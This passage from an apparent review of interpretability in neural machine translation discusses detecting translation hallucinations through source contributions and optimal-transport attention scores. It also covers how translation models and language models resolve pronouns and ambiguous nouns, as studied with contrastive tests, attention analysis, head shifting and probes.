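| Source share (ALTI+) | 98.7 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 12.5 |
| XNLI | 98.7 | 60.4 | 90.9 | 24.1 |
| Log-probability | 93.5 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 13.9 |
| LASER | 91.2 | 20.8 | 79.4 | 14.4 |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 6.0 | 70.2 | 14.2 |

The source share detected fully detached hallucinations with more than twice the precision of log-probability, and about as well as the best external models. COMET-QE did badly because it gave hallucinations and ordinary errors similar scores. This may be because quality estimators see few very bad translations in training.

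For all hallucinations together, the source share was much less useful. Its precision of 12.5% is only slightly better than the 9.5% from flagging everything. Averaging over the sentence is probably part of the problem, since a few unsupported words barely change the average if the model translated the rest properly. Some strongly detached hallucinations had source shares like those of fully detached ones, while others had shares closer to those of ordinary errors.

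All these precision figures would be lower in normal use, where hallucinations are far rarer than in a set selected for suspicious translations.

Dale and colleagues also used the source share to replace bad translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, and picked the one with the highest source share. Annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, 55% of which originally had hallucinated translations. Choosing by source share, COMET-QE or LaBSE reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3. LaBSE removed slightly more hallucinations than the other two. Source share and COMET-QE didn't differ significantly on hallucinations, but COMET-QE left fewer other errors.

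This shows that the source share is useful for choosing between translations, but not that a low share causes hallucinations, because the researchers selected among outputs and didn't change how much any prediction depended on the source.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) also built a hallucination detector from token contributions. They identified typical signs of hallucination by altering source sentences, then tested the detector on natural English-Chinese and German-English translations, where it did better than classifiers based on quality estimation or large pretrained models.

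### Unusual attention as a warning

Attention weights can also help detect hallucinations, despite their limits as explanations. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) averages the last decoder layer's cross-attention over all heads and target tokens, which gives each source token $j$ a share $\pi_j$ of the attention for the whole translation. It then measures how different these shares are from those of a normal translation.

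Optimal transport defines the difference between two distributions as the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the cost of moving it. In the simplest detector, the comparison is with equal attention to all $n$ source tokens, and every move costs the same. The distance is then

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

With five source tokens, equal attention would give each token 0.2. If one token has 0.8 and the others have 0.05 each, the distance from equal attention is 0.6, because 0.6 of the attention would have to move from that token to the others. A large distance means that attention is concentrated on a few tokens, which had been common in hallucinations.

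But correct translations also send a lot of attention to the end-of-sentence token. To allow for this, another version of the detector compares a translation's attention with that of good translations of similar length by the same model, and averages the distances to the closest few. The combined detector first checks for extreme concentration and makes this comparison only if it finds none. Guerreiro and colleagues report that their method beat all earlier detectors based on the translation model itself and was competitive with external ones.

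*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended the analysis to all six decoder layers, using almost the same German-English data. It measured distances slightly differently and added a score for how often the same source position gets the highest weight. The table gives the AUC in percent, combined over the layers.

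| Hallucination type | Concentration | Distance from good translations | Same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 93.7 | 80.1 | 95.7 |
| Strongly detached | 62.9 | 77.0 | 67.2 |
| Repetitions | 56.8 | 79.0 | 50.8 |

In fully detached hallucinations, the decoder attended most to the same source position at nearly every step, whereas in correct translations the position it attended to most moved around the source. The average shift in attention from one step to the next was 0.082 for hallucinations and 0.124 for correct translations.

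These results show that attention is more concentrated in hallucinations, as Guerreiro and colleagues had expected. The background section of the 2026 paper mistakenly gives low concentration as the warning sign.

How well concentration detected hallucinations depended heavily on the layer. For fully detached hallucinations, concentration had an AUC above 93 in layers 2 to 5, but only 58.4 in the first layer and 75.0 in the last. For repetitions, the last layer's AUC was 37.4, so attention there tended to be more concentrated for correct translations than for these hallucinations. Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute this to the last layer concentrating its attention whether or not the translation is good. Averaged attention from the last layer, which the original detector used, is therefore a poor choice for measuring concentration in this model.

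They also tested whether the method could tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. With the two kinds weighted equally, it was right 57.2% and 57.6% of the time on two datasets. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained to check facts scored 69.9% and 74.3%. The method can't detect when a summariser attends to the right passage but misstates it. A translation model could make the same kind of error, for example by attending to a negation and then leaving it out.

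## How models resolve pronouns and ambiguous words

The translation of a pronoun or a word with several meanings often depends on one clue, which makes it easier to check whether a model used the right information.

### Why *it* is hard to translate

The English sentence *It could get tangled in your hair* has three possible German translations, which begin with *Er*, *Sie* or *Es*. A German pronoun has to match the grammatical gender of its antecedent, the noun it refers to. If *it* refers to a bat mentioned in the previous sentence, the right choice is *Sie*, because the German word *Fledermaus* is feminine. The English word *bat* has no grammatical gender, so the model has to identify both the antecedent and the gender of its translation. Translation into Russian has the same problem, and some Russian verbs and adjectives must also agree with the pronoun.

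A model that translates one sentence at a time often has to guess which pronoun to use. In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) found that English *it* corresponded to German *es* 33% of the time in their training data, to *sie* 8% and to *er* 6%. Their test set, ContraPro, has 12,000 examples from subtitles, 4,000 for each German pronoun.

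ContraPro uses contrastive evaluation, like the tests of subject-verb agreement. A model gets an example right if it gives the human translation a higher probability than either of two copies with a wrong pronoun.

A Transformer without context was right 47% of the time overall, with 81% for *es*, 38% for *sie* and 22% for *er*. The best model with context, a recurrent model that also received the previous sentence in both languages, was right 60% of the time, compared with 44% for a recurrent model without context. On the same examples, BLEU rose only from 19.4 to 20.1, because a pronoun is just one word in the sentence.

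A correct answer shows only that the model scores the human translation higher than the two altered copies. When writing its own translation, the model might produce a different sentence. It would also have to use its own earlier translations, which may contain mistakes, as context.

Guessing can also make the results misleading. The Transformer without context was right 38% of the time when the antecedent was in the previous sentence, but 65% when it was more than three sentences back. It did better on the distant cases because *es* was the answer in three quarters of them, compared with 27% of the previous-sentence cases.

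The 2019 review *Context in Neural Machine Translation* describes an English-French test by Bawden and colleagues that avoids this problem. The English text stays the same, but the antecedent in the French translation of the previous sentence is masculine in half the cases and feminine in the other half. A model that ignores the previous French sentence gets exactly half right.

### Attention from *it* to the previous sentence

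To find out how a model uses context, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, trained an English-Russian Transformer that also received the previous English sentence. Anaphora resolution means finding a pronoun's antecedent. A second encoder processes the previous sentence, and the last layer of the main encoder combines two attention outputs for each source word:

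$$r_i = g_i \odot s_i + (1-g_i) \odot c_i$$

Here $s_i$ comes from the word's own sentence and $c_i$ from the previous one. The gate $g_i$ contains numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Information from the previous sentence can reach the translation only through $c_i$, so all of it passes through this one attention layer.

Context raised BLEU from 29.46 to 30.14, but with a random sentence as context the score was only 29.69. For sentences in which *it* referred to a noun in the previous sentence, context raised the score more, from 23.9 to 26.1. Within that group, the gain was 4.8 points when the Russian pronoun was feminine and 0.3 when it was masculine, probably because the model without context already tended to use the masculine.

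Most of the attention to the previous sentence went to its start and end tokens. Voita and colleagues suspect that the model attends to these tokens as a way of taking nothing from the context, which would make them attention sinks. When they counted only attention to actual words, *it* had the highest average attention to the previous sentence of all source words, 0.38.

They then checked whether this attention went to the antecedent. They averaged the weights over the heads, found the word with the highest weight, and compared it with the output of CoreNLP, a program that links pronouns to their antecedents. For *it*, attention agreed with the program 69% of the time, which was worse than always choosing the last noun (72%). But many of the sentences had only one noun, so the last-noun rule had no wrong noun to choose in them. The table gives the agreement, in percent, for sentences with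 more than one noun.

| Word chosen as antecedent | *it* | *you* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noun | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| First noun | 36 | 63 | 56 |
| Last noun | 52 | 29 | 35 |
| Word with the most attention | 58 | 67 | 62 |

Attention now did better than every simple rule, but only by 4 to 6 points. CoreNLP also makes mistakes, so Voita and colleagues had people mark the antecedent of *it* in 500 of the examples. When the annotators found the antecedent in the previous sentence, attention was right 72% of the time, CoreNLP 77% and the last-noun rule 54%.

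This is good evidence that the model's attention tends to find the antecedent of *it*. But Voita and colleagues didn't alter the attention weights, or check whether the Russian pronoun was correct more often when attention found the antecedent. Müller and colleagues trained the same kind of model on English-German news data, and it scored only slightly better on ContraPro than a Transformer without context (49% against 47%). They didn't examine its attention, so it is unclear whether the model failed to find the antecedent or found it and still chose the wrong pronoun. The model also receives only the English context, so it has no access to the German noun used in the previous translation.

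### The words that human translators use

In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), Yin, Fernandes and colleagues compared a model with professional translators. Twenty translators chose between masculine and feminine French pronouns for *it* and *they*, and highlighted the words that helped them decide. They were right 78.4% of the time without context, 90.6% with the previous English sentence, 93.0% with the previous French one, and 95.9% with five previous sentences in each language. The translators highlighted the antecedent about three times as often in French as in English, which makes sense because only the French noun has a gender.

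Yin and colleagues then trained a Transformer with five previous sentences in each language as context. They measured how much of the attention from the ambiguous pronoun went to the highlighted words. The share was 61% for the best encoder self-attention head, 13% for the best cross-attention head and 10% for the best decoder self-attention head. Equal attention to all tokens would have given 4%. So at least one encoder head often attended to the same English words as the translators, but no decoder head attended much to the French words, which the translators found more useful.

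To test whether the model depended on the highlighted words, they hid parts of the context and repeated the contrastive test. They did the same with two models that were trained with an extra penalty that pushed attention from the pronoun towards the highlighted words. One had the penalty from the start, and the other only after ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Hidden context | Ordinary model | Penalty from the start | Penalty added later |
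|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Highlighted words | 75.1 | 69.4 | 55.0 |
| Random 10% of words | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| All English context | 65.5 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| All French context | 70.6 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| All context | 65.3 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

For the ordinary model, hiding the highlighted words did only slightly more damage than hiding random ones. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't use the relevant context, but that seems too pessimistic. Judging by the 4% figure for equal attention, only about 4% of the tokens were highlighted. Hiding them removed 7.4 of the 17.2 points that context added, so they mattered more per word than the random ones.

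The models trained with the penalty clearly depended on the highlighted words. Without those words, accuracy in the last column fell to 55.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This was lower than the accuracy with no context at all, possibly because the remaining context was misleading.

The models with this greater dependence scored only slightly higher on a larger contrastive test with other examples, at 91.1% and 90.6% compared with 90.0%. The changed attention may not account for the whole gain, because training with the penalty also sampled the annotated examples more often, which may have given those models more exposure to pronouns.

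### Shifting a head's attention

Hiding a word removes it from the whole network, so the test can't identify the heads that use it. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, instead changed one head's attention at the pronoun and measured the effect on contrastive accuracy. They chose a set of tokens $X$, such as the antecedent, and gave it a fixed total weight $C$. The new weights are

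$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C}{|X|} & \text{if } j \in X \\[2ex] (1-C)\,\dfrac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{k \notin X}\alpha_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the original weight of token $j$ and $|X|$ is the number of tokens in the set. Suppose a head gives the antecedent 0.20 and two other tokens 0.60 and 0.20. With $C = 0.99$, the weights become 0.99, 0.0075 and 0.0025. With $C = 0.01$, they become 0.01, 0.7425 and 0.2475. If accuracy falls with the low value, the model was using the head's attention to the antecedent. If accuracy rises with the high value, the model could benefit from more of it.

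Mąka and colleagues applied this to two encoder-decoder models, OPUS-MT (an English-German model with six layers and eight heads per layer) and the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, after fine-tuning both on text with context. They tested attention from the English pronoun to the English antecedent, and from the target pronoun to the English pronoun, the English antecedent and the target antecedent.

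For the target antecedent, they separately tested attention to the decoder position that predicts it and to the next position, which receives it as input.

The heads with the largest effects were in decoder self-attention. In OPUS-MT, the strongest was in the top layer and attended from the pronoun to the position that predicts the antecedent. Reducing this attention to 1% lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

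The table gives the ContraPro accuracy (%) of two versions of OPUS-MT, one with one previous sentence as context and the other with three. "Shifted" means the researchers set the attention to 99%. "Trained" means they trained the head to attend this way by itself, without changing the rest of the model.

| Head | Attention from the German pronoun to | Shifted, one sentence | Trained, one sentence | Shifted, three sentences | Trained, three sentences |
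|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | 78.35 | 78.35 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Decoder layer 6, head 4 | Antecedent as output | 83.53 | 82.08 | 86.28 | 82.04 |
| Decoder layer 6, head 6 | Antecedent as output | 81.18 | 80.01 | 82.68 | 80.18 |
| Decoder layer 6, head 7 | Antecedent as input | 81.24 | 80.69 | 82.72 | 80.94 |
| Cross-attention layer 5, head 1 | English pronoun | 80.78 | 80.68 | 81.64 | 81.23 |

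For the shifted results, the researchers specified which word was the antecedent. The gain therefore shows that the model can use the information once the head attends to the antecedent, but not that the head can find it. The trained heads had to find it without this help, so they are a better test of what the model can learn. With one sentence of context, head 4 kept most of the gain after training, but with three sentences it kept less than half. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few distant antecedents, or that the vectors reaching the head don't contain enough information to find them.

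Training the heads hardly changed BLEU on ordinary text. With one sentence of context, the score was 34.40 before training and 34.50 after training head 4.

In the English-French tests of NLLB-200, several encoder heads attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, but shifting their attention didn't affect accuracy. Other heads gave the relevant word little attention, yet increasing that attention improved accuracy. A head's average attention therefore didn't reliably indicate its effect on the pronoun.

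Mąka and colleagues conclude that target context matters more than source context, but Yin and colleagues' model lost more accuracy without the English context than without the French. The two tests aren't equivalent, because hiding the English context removes it for all heads and layers, while if one encoder head is shifted, the others can still supply the same information. The models and language pairs also differed.

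### Selecting heads in decoder-only models

Shifting every head separately takes too long in a large language model. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, and testing each with ten relations between words would require 13,440 runs through the test set. The same researchers later proposed a faster method in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. It uses gradients to select the most promising heads, then shifts only those. The score for each example is

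$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \max_i P(w_i) - P(c)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the correct word and the $w_i$ are the wrong ones. If the model gives *Er* a probability of 0.5 and the correct *Sie* 0.3, then $L$ is 0.2. If *Sie* is more probable than the others, $L$ is zero and the example has no influence on the ranking. The gradient estimates how much $L$ would fall if a head gave slightly more attention to the antecedent. The researchers averaged this over the examples and shifted the top 3% of the combinations of head and relation.

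On ContraPro, this reduced the estimated time for EuroLLM 9B from 5,824 GPU hours to 175, consistent with the saving of more than 96% reported for the whole study. The ranking isn't accurate enough to replace the shifting test. In the comparisons with direct shifting, its average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68, where 1 would mean that every head that improves accuracy ranked above all the others.

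The study tested four decoder-only models (two sizes of EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B) on pronouns and other words that depend on context, in translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Some attention heads improved accuracy for several languages and several kinds of ambiguity, but the results for formality and noun inflection were not statistically significant.

High average attention often had no visible effect on performance. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a head in layer 14 attended strongly to the English pronoun when the model predicted its translation. The researchers set this attention to values from 1% to 99%, and accuracy never changed significantly. They suggest other heads provide the same information, and point to a head in layer 15 with similar attention. Reducing the attention of both heads together would test this.

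As in the encoder-decoder models, some gains from shifting attention were hard to reproduce through training. In EuroLLM 1.7B, shifting one head's attention to the German antecedent raised accuracy by 2.84 points, and training the head to attend there raised accuracy by 2.72. For another head, which attended to the English pronoun, shifting gained 3.58 points and training gained 1.00.

### Ambiguous nouns

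Choosing between the meanings of a noun usually requires less context than translating a pronoun. When Yin and colleagues asked translators to choose the right French word for an ambiguous English one, they were right 88.7% of the time, both without context and with the five previous sentences in each language. The sentence containing the word was usually enough, though some of the context sentences were mismatched, which may have hidden a small benefit.

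In their 2018 comparison of architectures, Tang and colleagues found that Transformers translate ambiguous words better than recurrent models do. In *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (2018), they suggested that the encoder gathers the necessary information before decoding begins, but they didn't test this idea. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) tested it with a probe in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*.

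The German noun *Schlange*, for example, can mean *snake* or *queue*. The probe received a vector for the noun and the vector of a possible translation, and predicted whether the translation was right in that sentence. As a baseline, the researchers used the noun's word vector, which is the same in every sentence, so the probe could at best learn the most frequent meaning. They also tested the decoder's state at the step that predicts the noun's translation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

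| Vector | German-English, recurrent | German-English, Transformer | German-French, recurrent | German-French, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Top encoder layer | 96.8 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Top decoder layer | 97.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 91.6 |

The encoder vectors did far better than the word vectors. Most of the improvement came in the first layer, and later layers added a little more. An earlier study by Marvin and Koehn (2018) had found no benefit from higher layers, but it used only 426 examples and compared different models instead of layers of the same model.

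These figures may be too high because Tang and colleagues split the examples at random. Each German sentence produced about seven examples, with different translations, so nearly every noun vector in the test set must also have appeared in training. The probe could therefore have memorised some of the answers. Keeping all the examples from a sentence in the same set would prevent this. An untrained encoder would be another useful control.

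The probe results also don't explain why Transformers translate ambiguous words better. The recurrent and Transformer encoders scored about the same when the recurrent vectors combined both reading directions, though this made them twice as long. The Transformer decoder scored lower than the recurrent one. Tang and colleagues suggest that a decoder state must also help choose among all the words in the vocabulary, which could make the meaning harder for the probe to extract.

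They also found that in the first layer of the Transformer encoder, 87% of the ambiguous nouns in the German-English model and 90% in the German-French model gave their highest self-attention weight to themselves. From the second layer on, much more of the attention went to other words. Compared with nouns in general, ambiguous nouns gave themselves less weight, and from the second layer on their attention was more concentrated.

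Tang and colleagues conclude that self-attention recognises ambiguous nouns and concentrates on the context words relevant to them. But they don't mention excluding the end-of-sentence token, and more attention to that token could produce the same pattern. The ambiguous nouns may also differ from other nouns in frequency. A more direct test would be to check whether the attention goes to words that indicate the right meaning.

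If the probe results are right, the encoder has largely determined a noun's meaning before the decoder writes anything, and the decoder only needs to attend to that noun to find it. The results don't show whether the decoder chooses the translation this way. Researchers could test this by replacing the encoder vector for *Schlange* in a sentence about a queue with one from a sentence about a snake, and checking whether the translation changes to *snake*. The encoder can't determine a pronoun's gender in advance, because the right gender depends on which noun the translation has already used.
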